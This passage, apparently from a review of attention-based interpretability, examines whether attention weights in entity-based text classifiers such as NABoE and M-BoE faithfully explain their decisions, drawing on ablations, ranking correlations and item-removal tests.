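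A single discussion can also put an entity into the top five. Kirlian photography, which produces images of glowing outlines around objects, is an unlikely leading topic for a medical group. It probably appears in the *sci.med* row because of one thread, "Re: Krillean Photography", which is listed under that class in Hugging Face's *cls 20newsgroups SubjectVsLabel BaseDefault*, a list of subject lines and their classes. The row also lists Kirlian separately, apparently a second title for the same subject, so the count may have split one topic in two.

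A wrongly linked entity can still be a good clue to the class. Training adjusts each entity's vector, so in this collection the vector for the Department of Defense can come to represent the letters "DoD" as motorcyclists used them. A reader might conclude from the table that the classifier associates motorcycles with the military, when it may have learned only that "DoD" is common in one group. Printing the name used in the text before each entity, as in "DoD → United States Department of Defense", would prevent this mistake.

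The attention formula helps explain how wrong links get large weights. NABoE gives more weight to candidates with high commonness, and an unusual name such as "BD's" may have only one candidate, which then has a commonness of 1. Attention can only weight candidates in the dictionary, and the Denizens of Doom would probably fall below its 3% cut-off for commonness even if they had a Wikipedia entry.

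The classifier can also be accurate on a class whose row looks odd. NABoE-entity had an F1 score of 0.956 on *rec.motorcycles*, compared with 0.822 on *comp.graphics*, where all five top entities look sensible. The collection has four other computing groups that are easy to confuse with *comp.graphics*, but fewer groups similar to *rec.motorcycles*. The names of regular posters, however, would be a poor clue in posts from another year. Removing headers, signatures and quoted lines would show how much the classifier depends on them.

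### What the count leaves out

Yamada and Shindo grouped documents by their true class, so each row includes documents that the model misclassified. For example, the model classified the *acq* story about ExxonMobil and ZENEX as *crude*, but the story's top entity still counted toward the *acq* row. The model made few such errors in R8, about 83 at an accuracy of 96.2%, but it misclassified about 1,030 posts in 20 Newsgroups. Its F1 score on *talk.politics.misc* was only 0.680, so the row for that class draws on many posts that the model assigned to other classes.

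The count also ignores the size of the largest weight. An entity scores one point whether its weight is 0.9 or barely above those of a hundred others, and the runner-up scores nothing. The count can also underrate repeated entities if it compares the weights of single mentions. For example, if a story mentions OPEC once with a weight of 0.10 and Petroleum five times with a weight of 0.08 each time, OPEC gets the point, although Petroleum's total weight is four times as large.

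Each row is compiled separately, so the same entity can appear in more than one. Algorithm is in the top five for both *comp.graphics* and *sci.crypt*, and Christian ethics for both *alt.atheism* and *talk.religion.misc*. Balance of trade appears under *trade* and *interest*, and Money market under *interest* and *money-fx*. These entities may separate their two classes from the rest of the collection, but the table is no evidence that they help separate the two classes from each other.

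The table also doesn't show which class an entity favoured. Balance of trade may have received the most attention in many *interest* stories while favouring *trade*, with other entities outweighing it. The table would look the same if it had helped the model choose *interest*.

Rare entities seldom make the list, even if they decide how individual stories are classified. Neither ExxonMobil nor ZENEX is in the top five for *crude*, though the two names may have led the classifier to label the *acq* story as *crude*.

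Interpreting the relevance of the top entities also requires comparing them with the most frequent entities in each class, which Yamada and Shindo do not report doing. Listing the most frequent entities requires no trained classifier, and Petroleum would presumably rank high in oil stories. If such a list closely resembled the attention table, the relevance of the table's entities would mainly reflect the subjects of the documents.

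In NABoE, the vectors learned from Wikipedia already place related words and entities near each other, so even an untrained attention step with positive parameters would probably give large weights to on-topic entities. A table of the untrained version's most attended entities would help show how much of the pattern came from learning to classify.

### Better tables

The easiest improvement is to group documents by predicted class. Suppose Interest rate gets the most attention in six of ten *interest* stories and Balance of trade in the other four, and the model classifies three of those four as *trade*. Grouping by true class gives Balance of trade a 40% share of the *interest* row. Grouping by predicted class moves the three errors to the *trade* row, leaving Balance of trade with one of the seven stories in the *interest* row. A separate table of errors could show which entities got the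 most attention when the model confused one class with another.

A second improvement would rank entities by how distinctive they are. Let $n_{e,c}$ be the number of documents in class $c$ where entity $e$ comes top, and $N_c$ the number of documents in that class. With the same two counts for all other classes combined, a suitable ratio is

$$R_{e,c} = \frac{(n_{e,c}+0.5)/(N_c+1)}{(n_{e,\text{other}}+0.5)/(N_{\text{other}}+1)} .$$

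The small constants keep the ratio finite when an entity never comes top in other classes. For example, if a class has 100 documents and the other classes have 900, an entity that comes top in 20 of the 100 and 90 of the 900 has a ratio of about 2. Another that comes top in 8 of the 100 and none of the 900 has a ratio of about 150, so it moves ahead of the first.

Under this measure, an entity that comes top in one document in the class and nowhere else gets a ratio of about 27, which also puts it ahead of the entity with 20 documents. The table therefore needs a minimum count and should print the counts. The measure would not remove the odd entries either. Posters' names are likely to score highly, since people tend to post in one or two groups.

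Neither change shows whether an entity raised or lowered the class's score. For that, the table has to replace attention weights with contributions. An entity's contribution to a class is its attention weight times the score that its own vector gives to that class. For every document, a program could calculate how much each entity contributed to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, adding up repeated mentions. It could then average the results for each predicted class and list the largest positive and negative values. In the invented story from the previous section, Exchange rate would head the list for *money-fx*, even though Interest rate had the larger weight.

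The choice of average would affect which entities the table shows. An entity that adds 2 points to the lead in 5 of 100 documents has the same average as one that adds 0.1 points in all of them. Averaging only over documents that contain the entity would rank the first higher, so a company such as ExxonMobil might appear in the table. A useful table would give both averages and the number of documents that contain each entity. For NABoE-entity, it could also give the share of the lead that the listed entities account for, since the lead is the sum of all the entities' contributions and a constant.

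### Errors and selected successes

Yamada and Shindo examined a random sample of 50 errors. All the classes they name are from R8, where the model made about 83 errors, so the sample probably covers more than half of them. Besides the 13 mix-ups between *interest* and *money-fx*, there were 22 between *acq* and *earn*.

The pair *acq* and *earn* produced 44% of the errors in the sample, but the table of top entities gives little sign of this. Their rows have no entity in common, and both lists look sensible. The pair produced so many errors partly because they are the two largest classes in R8. Their F1 scores were still high, at 0.966 and 0.980, compared with 0.885 for *interest* and 0.898 for *money-fx*. A reader looking for signs of confusion in the table would have noticed *interest* and *money-fx* instead, because Money market appears under both.

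The error analysis addresses what the classifier relies on more directly than the table does, because it starts from particular decisions. Yamada and Shindo observed that the model tended to do badly when a document contained entities that strongly indicated the wrong class. Their examples are the oil-company story and the *money-fx* story that repeatedly mentions Interest rate. They do not report how often the model correctly classified *acq* stories that mentioned oil companies. If it usually did, the company names alone can't explain the error in the oil-company story.

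The evidence from M-BoE is more selective. Nishikawa and colleagues looked at news stories that M-BoE classified correctly and M-BERT, the multilingual language model they had built it on, did not. They present three examples, each with the three entities that had the largest attention weights:

| Language | Subject of the story | Correct class | Top three entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | A 3.28% fall in Taiwanese shares | Markets | Stock certificate, Share price, Taiwan Capitalization Weighted Stock Index |
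| Chinese | A call to open Japan's currency market to more traders | Economics | Ministry of the Treasury, Financial transaction, Competition (economics) |
| Russian | Changes to Russian pension law | Government and social affairs | Federal law, Pension Fund of the Russian Federation, Kremlin Press Secretary |

Nishikawa and colleagues rightly describe the entities as highly relevant, but the Chinese story may contain a wrong link. The story concerns Japan's finance ministry of the 1990s, whereas Ministry of the Treasury appears to be Wikipedia's title for a ministry of the old imperial court with the same Japanese name. As with the Department of Defense, the entity may still have helped the classifier.

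The three stories are among at least 380 or so test documents that M-BoE classified correctly and M-BERT did not. This estimate follows from M-BoE's average lead in accuracy, which was 1.8 percentage points in Japanese, 4.2 in Chinese and 3.6 in Russian, with 4,000 test documents in each language. Nishikawa and colleagues do not explain how they picked the three, and they give no examples where M-BERT was right and M-BoE wrong. If M-BoE's top entities were just as relevant when M-BoE was wrong, their relevance would not explain its successes.

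It is also unclear whether the entities made the difference in the three stories, because M-BoE's classifier also receives the language model's summary of the whole text. Nishikawa and colleagues trained the language model together with the entity vectors, so the summary may have changed too.

### When people judge the highlighted words

Outside judges avoid the problem of researchers assessing their own examples. A physician assessed passages as explanations of medical codes for Mullenbach and colleagues, without knowing which method had selected each one. Each passage had four words chosen by the method and five words of context on either side.

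Of the 100 passages each method produced, 48 were informative for description matching, 46 for attention, 41 for a logistic regression based on single words, and 36 for a convolutional network without attention. With 100 codes, each figure has a sampling error of about five percentage points, so the differences among the top three could be due to chance. Only one physician took part, so the study cannot show whether other doctors would have agreed.

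The physician judged whether a passage medically supported a code, so the ratings would have been the same whatever the classifier had done with the passage. For an aneurysm code, for example, attention and the logistic regression picked the same words, about a "hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm", and both got credit for an informative passage. The two classifiers work in different ways, and the rating could not show whether either had relied on those words.

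A low rating is equally hard to interpret. For a heart-failure code, attention selected a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician did not mark as informative. The logistic regression selected one containing "systolic dysfunction", which the physician marked as highly informative. But valve trouble often accompanies heart failure, so the attention model may have used the valve passage as a clue, in which case the passage would be a faithful explanation despite its low rating.

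Patra and Moniz (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Attention Networks for Entity Recognition*, checked attention against human annotations instead of a judge's opinion. They trained a classifier to decide whether a news sentence contained a person, a location, an organization or a miscellaneous name, with separate attention weights for each type. They trained it using only yes-or-no labels for whole sentences. They then treated the words that received enough attention as the model's guesses at the names, and compared them with the annotated names.

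Patra and Moniz's best version had an F-score of 81.1, compared with 92.8 for a model trained on the marked names. The classifier therefore often gave high attention weights to the right words, even though it had never been shown where the names were. It also gave high weights to words that tend to appear near names, such as "at" before a place and "President" before a person. Patra and Moniz removed common words like "at" and "in" from the guesses, since they would count as mistakes against the answer key.

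That step improves a tool for finding names, but it would be the wrong correction for an explanation. A classifier that only has to decide whether a sentence mentions a person can use "President" as evidence. If it does, a faithful explanation should include the word, but scoring against the answer key penalizes including it because annotators marked only the names.

The scores also show that a model can classify well without its attention matching the names that humans marked. A simpler version of the model had an F-score of 65.8 on finding names, 15.3 points below the best version, but the two were almost equally accurate at deciding which types of name a sentence contained, at 95.5% and 95.6%.

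In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked whether attention weights help people at work. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomized trial. A transformer model suggested a type for each article and gave its probability. The interface showed the attention weights on the abstract as background colour, text darkness or a bar under each word, except in a control condition, which showed plain text.

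The experts rated the usefulness of the highlighted words and of the probability on a scale from 1 to 5. The reported averages for the words ranged from 1.57 to 2.58, depending on the type of article and the display, while those for the probability were always above 4. The model was highly accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.97, so the experts had good reason to value its confidence. They may have learned little from the highlighted words that they couldn't see for themselves in an abstract.

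The display made a considerable difference. For systematic reviews, highlighted words averaged 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars, although people can usually compare lengths more precisely than shades. Background colour also scored lowest for mental demand, at 37.2 out of 100, compared with 48.5 for bars and 46.1 for plain text. Plain text caused the least frustration, perhaps because the experts were already used to it.

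These averages come from only five experts and may not hold for doctors in general. But the experts found the attention weights more helpful when they were shown as a background colour instead of a bar. This change of display does not alter the classifier, its weights or its decision, so it cannot make the weights more faithful. It is therefore difficult to treat such ratings as a measure of faithfulness.

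## What ablations and retraining show

In an ablation, researchers remove part of the model, usually retrain it, and count how many more mistakes it makes, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the highlighted words. Yamada and Shindo ran several ablations of NABoE. The results are good evidence that attention makes the model more accurate, but much weaker evidence about which entities led to a particular decision.

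### Removing attention from NABoE

Yamada and Shindo trained four versions of NABoE-entity. The complete version uses both attention features, cosine and commonness. Two versions keep only one of them, and the last uses uniform attention. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Attention | 20 Newsgroups | R8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 86.3 | 96.2 |
| Commonness only | 84.9 | 94.9 |
| Cosine only | 84.6 | 95.6 |
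| Uniform | 82.2 | 94.3 |

Compared with the complete version, uniform attention raised the number of errors from about 1,030 to about 1,340 on 20 Newsgroups, and from 83 to about 125 on R8. The F1 score on R8, which weights all eight classes equally, fell from 91.5 to 86.9. It fell more than accuracy did, but a few stories in a tiny class such as *grain* can change this score a lot.

The largest effect was on quiz bowl, a trivia game in which each question describes something that the player must name. NABoE treats the possible answers as classes, with 303 for history and 424 for literature. With uniform attention, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 84.5% on history questions and from 97.9% to 94.3% on literature questions. Errors on the 511 history questions rose from about 30 to about 79.

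The two single-feature versions are too close to rank. Commonness alone did better on 20 Newsgroups, by 0.3 points, and cosine alone did better on R8, by 0.7 points, or about 15 stories. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program can give slightly different results. Yamada and Shindo mention no repeated runs, and another run might reverse either result, though it is much less likely to erase a gap of 4 or 10 points.

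The ablations also cannot show how much commonness contributes by itself. On 20 Newsgroups, adding it to uniform attention gains 2.7 points, but removing it from the complete version loses only 1.7. The two features presumably overlap, since the usual meaning of a name is often also the one that fits the document.

The commonness-only version's raw scores are computed without using the rest of the document, so the ratio between two candidates' weights is the same in every document that contains both. This version still achieves about two-thirds of the full gain on 20 Newsgroups (2.7 of 4.1 points) and about a third on R8. A good part of the benefit of attention therefore comes from weights computed without regard to the document's topic.

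Yamada and Shindo removed features of the attention function. All four versions still receive every entity in a story, including OPEC and Petroleum, and only the rule for weighting them changes. The name "feature ablation" can be misleading because a feature can also be something in the text, such as the presence of OPEC. Removing that kind of feature would mean deleting OPEC from the documents.

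Uniform attention also makes NABoE-entity ignore every word that names no entity, because the average word vector affects the classifier only through the cosine. Losing those words seems to explain only part of the lost accuracy. The commonness-only version ignores them too, and it is only 1.4 points less accurate than the complete version on 20 Newsgroups and 1.3 points less on R8.

### How much of the gain comes from sorting candidates

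Yamada and Shindo also tried two entity linkers, TAGME and Wikifier, in place of the dictionary. These linkers choose one entity for each name before the attention step. The table shows how many points of accuracy attention added in each case.

| Source of entities | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | History | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 4.1 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| TAGME | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
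| Wikifier | 0.7 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

All twelve differences favour attention, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, even though the comparisons share test sets.

On history questions, attention added almost ten points with the dictionary but less than one with either linker. With uniform attention, both linkers scored about 92% and the dictionary only 84.5%. Most likely, the dictionary's wrong candidates lowered its score, and attention raised it again by giving them little weight. If so, attention helped on these questions mainly by doing entity linking.

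The R8 results don't fit this explanation. Attention helped about as much with TAGME as with the dictionary, and it helped most with Wikifier. Attention also lowers the weight of entities that are correct but irrelevant, which may matter more in R8. The linkers also miss some names, so the rows differ in more than the number of wrong candidates.

If attention mostly removes wrong candidates, a large weight on OPEC may show little more than that OPEC was a correct reading of a name in the story. Many other entities in the story would also be correct readings.

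### The same test on M-BoE

Nishikawa and colleagues built M-BoE on two language models, M-BERT and XLM-R. They trained each version ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results, which makes small differences easier to trust than in NABoE. These are the average accuracies for the seven languages other than English on MLDoc, the collection of news stories in four classes:

| Version | With M-BERT | With XLM-R |
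|---|---|---|
| Both attention features | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Cosine only | 72.8 | 81.8 |
| Commonness only | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| No attention | 70.5 | 81.1 |
| Language model without entities | 71.4 | 80.2 |

With M-BERT, adding entities without attention gave an accuracy 0.9 points lower than adding no entities. This difference is too small to show that unweighted entities do harm, because the 95% confidence interval for M-BERT alone is 1.4 points either way. With XLM-R, entities without attention raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Attention therefore probably accounts for all of the gain from entities with M-BERT and about half of it with XLM-R.

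This ablation is cleaner than NABoE's in one respect. M-BoE's classifier receives the language model's summary of the text directly, so it still has information from the words when attention is removed.

Nishikawa and colleagues also tried a commercial entity linker in place of the dictionary. With M-BERT, attention added 1.3 points using the linker and 3.6 using the dictionary, which again suggests that attention was sorting candidate entities. With XLM-R, the gains were 1.4 and 1.1 points respectively, so the pattern did not hold.

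In another test they removed a random share of the entities from the documents, both in training and in use. The more entities M-BoE kept, the more accurate it was. Without attention there was no consistent trend, and extra entities sometimes lowered accuracy. Attention apparently lets the model benefit from a long list of candidates that would otherwise add as much noise as information. Because the entities were removed at random, the test shows that having more of them helps, but it would give the same result whether the model relied on OPEC or on a hundred minor entities.

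### From accuracy to a single decision

These comparisons reveal little about any one story. On R8, NABoE-entity was right on 96.2% of stories with attention and on 94.3% with uniform attention. Both versions must have been right on at least 90.5% of stories, even if they never failed on the same one. For those stories, the difference in accuracy doesn't show whether attention mattered.

The invented story about interest rates and exchange rates shows how attention can change the scores but not the decision. With the learned weights, *money-fx* beat *interest* by 0.78 points. If each of the three entities gets a weight of one third, and nothing else changes, the lead is

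$$\frac{2.0 - 0.2 + 0}{3} = 0.60 .$$

The classifier still chooses *money-fx*, and Exchange rate is still the reason. An accuracy test would record no benefit from attention in this story.

The 310 extra errors on 20 Newsgroups are a net figure, so attention might have corrected 310 posts and introduced no errors, or corrected 600 and introduced 290 errors. Yamada and Shindo do not report how many labels changed in each direction, or which entities those posts contained.

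### Attention that a task does not need

Before treating attention weights as a possible explanation, Wiegreffe and Pinter require a model to perform better with learned weights than with uniform ones. They tested recurrent networks, which mix neighbouring words into each word's vector, by training each network once with learned attention and once with uniform attention.

On posts about hockey and baseball from 20 Newsgroups, the F1 score was 94.2 with learned attention and 93.4 with uniform attention. The test set has 334 posts, so the difference is about three posts. On AG News the scores were 96.4 and 96.0. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news collections from the rest of their study. Learned attention made the largest difference in predicting diabetes from hospital records, where uniform weights lowered the score from 77.5 to 70.6. These records average 1,858 words, and in a text that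 long, a single relevant phrase has almost no influence on an equally weighted average.

NABoE passes this test on all four of its tasks, most clearly on history questions. It passes even on 20 Newsgroups, the source of the hockey and baseball posts on which the recurrent network barely needed attention. These results are compatible because NABoE has to separate twenty classes, some very similar, and its input includes wrong candidate entities that a word-based model doesn't receive. It also has no recurrent network to help with classification. When Wiegreffe and Pinter used a network that processes each word separately, uniform weights lowered the score on the diabetes records by nearly 30 points. Whether attention is necessary therefore depends on the model and its input as well as on the documents.

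Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, take the results on the easy collections to mean that some tasks are too simple for attention to matter. That is a fair reading of the accuracy figures, but a model trained with attention may still rely on its weights for those tasks, even if it could have been trained to do about as well without them.

### What the task needs and what the model uses

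Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tested both possibilities. They trained some networks with uniform attention from the start, and in networks trained with learned attention they made the weights uniform only at test time. The first four rows of the table are tasks with a single text, either a film review (SST and IMDB), a news story or a Yelp review. The last two rows are tasks with two texts. In SNLI, the network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and in CNN it answers questions about news articles.

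| Task | Accuracy with attention | Points lost, retrained | Points lost, changed at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| AG News | 96.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| CNN | 63.4 | 30.8 | 55.9 |

On IMDB and Yelp, a network trained without attention can do almost as well as one trained with it, but removing the attention weights from a network trained with them makes its performance noticeably worse. IMDB would therefore come close to failing a test that selects tasks by whether training with attention improves performance, even though the trained network evidently depends on its attention weights to some extent. The test is useful for choosing tasks on which attention matters, but failing it doesn't show that a particular model doesn't depend on its attention weights.

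Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, show that a variable can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another. They measure a fixed model's reliance on a variable by scrambling the variable and dividing the new average error by the old one. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles. They then look for the highest and lowest ratios among all models of a given type that predict about equally well.

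Suppose that nearly every story that mentions OPEC also mentions Petroleum. One classifier might rely on OPEC and another on Petroleum, with the same accuracy. If researchers deleted OPEC from every document and retrained the first classifier, it could rely on Petroleum instead and be just as accurate. They might then wrongly conclude that the original classifier had not relied on OPEC.

Testing a fixed model avoids this mistake, but Hooker and Mentch (2019) warn in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that changing inputs only at test time can force a model to make predictions about cases unlike any in its training data. In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and scrambling pregnancy alone makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men.

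One simulation applied this kind of test to random forests and neural networks with ten variables whose true importance was known. When two of the variables were strongly correlated, the test ranked them above others that were equally important. This did not happen with linear models. NABoE's last step is linear but its attention weights are not, so the result is only partly reassuring.

A similar problem may explain some of the losses on IMDB and Yelp. A network trained on averages dominated by a few words has never learned to classify the averages it now receives, in which every word counts equally. Vashishth and colleagues similarly attribute the smaller losses after retraining to the network's becoming more robust to the altered weights. The loss at test time therefore reflects both the network's reliance on its weights and its unfamiliarity with the new averages, and the figures do not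 show how much each contributes.

The result of such a test can depend heavily on how it removes words. In *ICE* (2026), attention in the language model Llama 3.2 scored 86.4% for faithfulness on a sentence-pair task when the test deleted words, but 42.6% when it replaced them with other text. A score of about 50% is no better than random.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights inside three transformer models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) with constants, using each model's average weights over many texts. They left the rest of each transformer unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top for each task. Performance fell by 8% on average, and fell more for stronger models.

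Constant weights, unlike uniform weights, can favour some words over others. Most of the averages concentrate on a word itself and its neighbours, so they preserve a useful pattern. With constant weights, one version of RoBERTa was 87% accurate on film-review sentences, compared with 91% for the original. Accuracy was 80% when each word could attend only to itself. NABoE's commonness-only version is comparable because its weights favour some entities over others regardless of the document. Comparing learned attention only with uniform attention can make it seem that a model's accuracy depends on choosing entities to suit each document, when a fixed preference would do nearly as well.

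Grimsley and colleagues make the more basic argument that attention weights cannot support causal explanations, because a causal test has to change one thing and hold the others fixed, and nobody can do this with attention in a neural network. This objection clearly applies to retraining, because training NABoE with uniform attention also changes its entity vectors and classifier. The 4.1-point difference on 20 Newsgroups is therefore between two whole models. The objection is weaker when researchers change the weights in a trained NABoE without changing its vectors.

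### Whether attention to a single text is only a gate

Vashishth and colleagues have an explanation for the contrast in their table between one text and two. In their networks for single texts, the raw attention score of item $i$ is

$$a_i = c^{\top} \tanh(W h_i + b),$$

where $c$, $W$ and $b$ are the same for every document. The score depends only on the item's own vector $h_i$. They compare this with a gate, a common component of neural networks that multiplies each item by a number computed from that item, and so lets more or less of it through. They conclude that weights on single texts are not really attention and do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. When there are two texts, the score for a word in one also depends on the other, and they consider such weights interpretable. Bibal and colleagues list this among the findings that attention may be an explanation on some tasks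 and not on others.

The design of the network offers a simpler explanation for the very large losses on SNLI. Vashishth and colleagues describe a classifier that receives only a weighted average of the first text, so the second text affects the result only through the attention weights. With uniform attention, the network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second without any information about the second. Its accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three equally common answers. This shows that the network needs its second input, but the result would look the same whether or not the individual weights were good explanations.

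NABoE classifies single texts, but the claim about gates covers only its commonness-only version, where the raw score depends only on the name and the entity. The complete version also uses the cosine between each entity and the whole document, so it can weight the same entity differently in different documents, which a gate based only on the entity could not do. If the parameters are 4 for cosine and 2 for commonness, as in the invented example, and Apple Inc. has a commonness of 0.6, then a cosine of 0.5 in a story about computers gives a raw score of 3.2, and a cosine of 0.1 in a recipe gives 1.6. Relative to a competitor whose score stays the same, Apple Inc. would get about five times as much weight in the computer story as in the recipe.

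Vashishth and colleagues say that attention weights are interpretable when they come from "two vectors which are both functions of the input". NABoE's cosine meets this condition, even though the model has only one text. On their account, then, NABoE's weights are interpretable if one goes by the formula but not if one goes by the number of texts. The formula seems the better criterion, since their argument is based on how the network computes the weights.

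Even a true gate's weights explain something about the decision, since an item multiplied by zero can't contribute to the average. The comparison also leaves out that softmax makes items compete, whereas an ordinary gate treats each item separately.

The main weakness of a gate as an explanation is that it can let through items that favour opposite classes. Vashishth and colleagues give the example of the review "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", in which "great", "too" and "bad" got the largest weights. This agrees with Sun and Lu's analysis, in which training tended to raise the scores of words typical of either class.

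That weakness remains even when a model compares each item with the document. In the invented story, NABoE makes this comparison and still gives the largest weight to an entity that favours the losing class.

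## Do the most attended items matter most?

Researchers measure how much each item affects a trained model's output and check whether the items with the most attention also have the most effect. Jain and Wallace compared whole rankings of words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the weighted average and counted how many decisions changed. Both studies found that attention weights indicate importance poorly in recurrent networks but much better in simpler networks that resemble NABoE.

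### Comparing two rankings

Jain and Wallace trained two-class classifiers on seven collections, including film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, hospital records, and the hockey and baseball posts from 20 Newsgroups. Most of their networks run a bidirectional LSTM over the text before the attention step. This recurrent network reads the text both forwards and backwards, so any word can influence any other word's vector. For comparison, they also trained networks that process each word separately before taking the attention-weighted average.

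They ranked the words in each test document by attention weight, gradient importance and leave-one-out importance. They measured the effect of leaving a word out as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. Their gradient measure also ignores sign, so neither measure, like attention, shows whether a word raises or lowers the probability of a class.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

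$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the invented story about interest rates and exchange rates, attention ranks Interest rate first, Exchange rate second and Bank (geography) third. Ranking them by the size of their contributions swaps the first two. Two of the three pairs are in the same order in both rankings, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 67% here.

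The table gives the average τ between attention and the other measures. Each cell has one number for each of the two classes.

| Collection | Gradient, recurrent network | Gradient, averaging network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball, hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News (world, business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
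| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Tweets about drugs | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Hospital records, anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

On baseball posts, attention and gradient importance ranked only 54% of word pairs in the same order in the recurrent network, where about 50% is expected by chance. In the averaging network they agreed on more than 80%. Agreement was higher in the averaging network in every row of the results table. The same was true on average for leave-one-out importance, with Kendall's τ about 0.375 higher in the averaging networks. Jain and Wallace suspect the gap arises because the recurrent network mixes other words into each word's vector before attention weights it.

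The lowest correlations come from the hockey and baseball posts, where Wiegreffe and Pinter found that learned attention improved the F1 score by less than a point. When equal weights do almost as well, training does little to push large weights onto the decisive words. The correlations of 0.08 and 0.13 may therefore reflect the task as much as attention in recurrent networks.

### The exception that fits NABoE

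Jain and Wallace's warnings concern recurrent networks, and they treat averaging networks as a side issue. They write that attention agrees with the other measures only in a very simple encoder, "as one might expect". But the averaging networks are the relevant comparison for a bag-of-entities model. NABoE-entity is even simpler than they are, because it takes a weighted average of the entity vectors directly, while the averaging networks first pass each word's vector through a small layer. Anyone who cites the title *Attention is not Explanation* against the table with OPEC in it is relying on results for a different kind of model.

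Part of the agreement in averaging networks is built into the comparison. When they computed gradients, Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed. For a two-class version of NABoE-entity, their measure then works out as

$$g_i = p\,(1-p)\;\alpha_i\,|u_i| ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of one class and $u_i$ is the entity's own margin between the two classes. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every entity, so this measure ranks entities by the size of their contributions. The attention weight is one of the two factors in a contribution, and the two rankings will tend to agree unless the own margins vary a great deal.

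The comparison is still fair, because the attention weight is a factor in what an entity contributes. But with a τ of 0.65, a classifier's attention weights could rank more than 80% of pairs correctly and still put the wrong entity first in many documents, as in the invented story.

NABoE might also score below 0.65, because its attention step has only two parameters. The attention step in these averaging networks has many more, so training can do much more to make it favour words that separate the classes.

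### Taking out the top item

Serrano and Smith used questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, sorted by rating into five or ten classes. One of their main models is a hierarchical attention network with recurrent encoders. It combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, then combines the sentence vectors into a document vector. They tested only the attention weights in the last step, which in this model are weights on sentences.

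The basic test sets the largest attention weight to zero and divides the other weights by their sum, so they add up to 1 again. The final classifier then runs on the new weighted average. Without the rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training. A comparison test does the same with a randomly chosen item in place of the top one.

Serrano and Smith removed items after the encoder had run, so they tested only whether attention ranks its own inputs correctly. They call this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out measure is more demanding because it removes a word from the text, which can change every other word's vector.

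Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the output probabilities more than removing a random sentence in the vast majority of documents. In most of the exceptions, the two sentences had nearly equal weights. But even when the highest weight was 0.4 larger than the random sentence's, the difference in effect was often close to zero, and few decisions changed. The table shows the percentage of test documents with each outcome.

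| Collection | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Either sentence flips it | Neither flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

In the remaining 1% to 3% of documents, only the random sentence flipped the decision. On Yahoo Answers, the top sentence was therefore about seven times as likely as the random one to be the only one that flipped the decision, and on Amazon it was about three times as likely. The weights clearly carry some information about importance.

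It is still surprising that removing the top sentence left about nine in ten decisions unchanged, since the Yahoo texts average about six sentences and the Amazon reviews about four, so the test often removes a sizeable part of the document. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough for the right answer, as when a question about sport mentions sport more than once. Counting flips is also a coarse measure, because a sentence whose removal lowers the probability of the chosen class from 0.99 to 0.55 mattered a lot, but the test records no change.

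### What removal does in an averaging classifier

In NABoE-entity, simple algebra gives the effect of this test. Let $M$ be the margin between two classes with equal constants, so that $M$ is the weighted average of the entities' own margins $u_i$. Removing entity $j$ takes its contribution out of the sum, and rescaling divides what is left by $1 - \alpha_j$:

$$M' = \frac{M - \alpha_j u_j}{1 - \alpha_j} .$$

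Subtracting the old margin from the new one gives

$$M' - M = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(M - u_j) .$$

The same formula holds for a single class score, with the entity's own score in place of its margin. It rewrites the earlier leave-one-out formula so that every term on the right-hand side is known before the entity is removed. The first factor grows with attention, from 0.11 at a weight of 0.1 to 1 at a weight of 0.5. The second factor is the difference between the average and the entity's own margin, which can be zero even when the weight is large.

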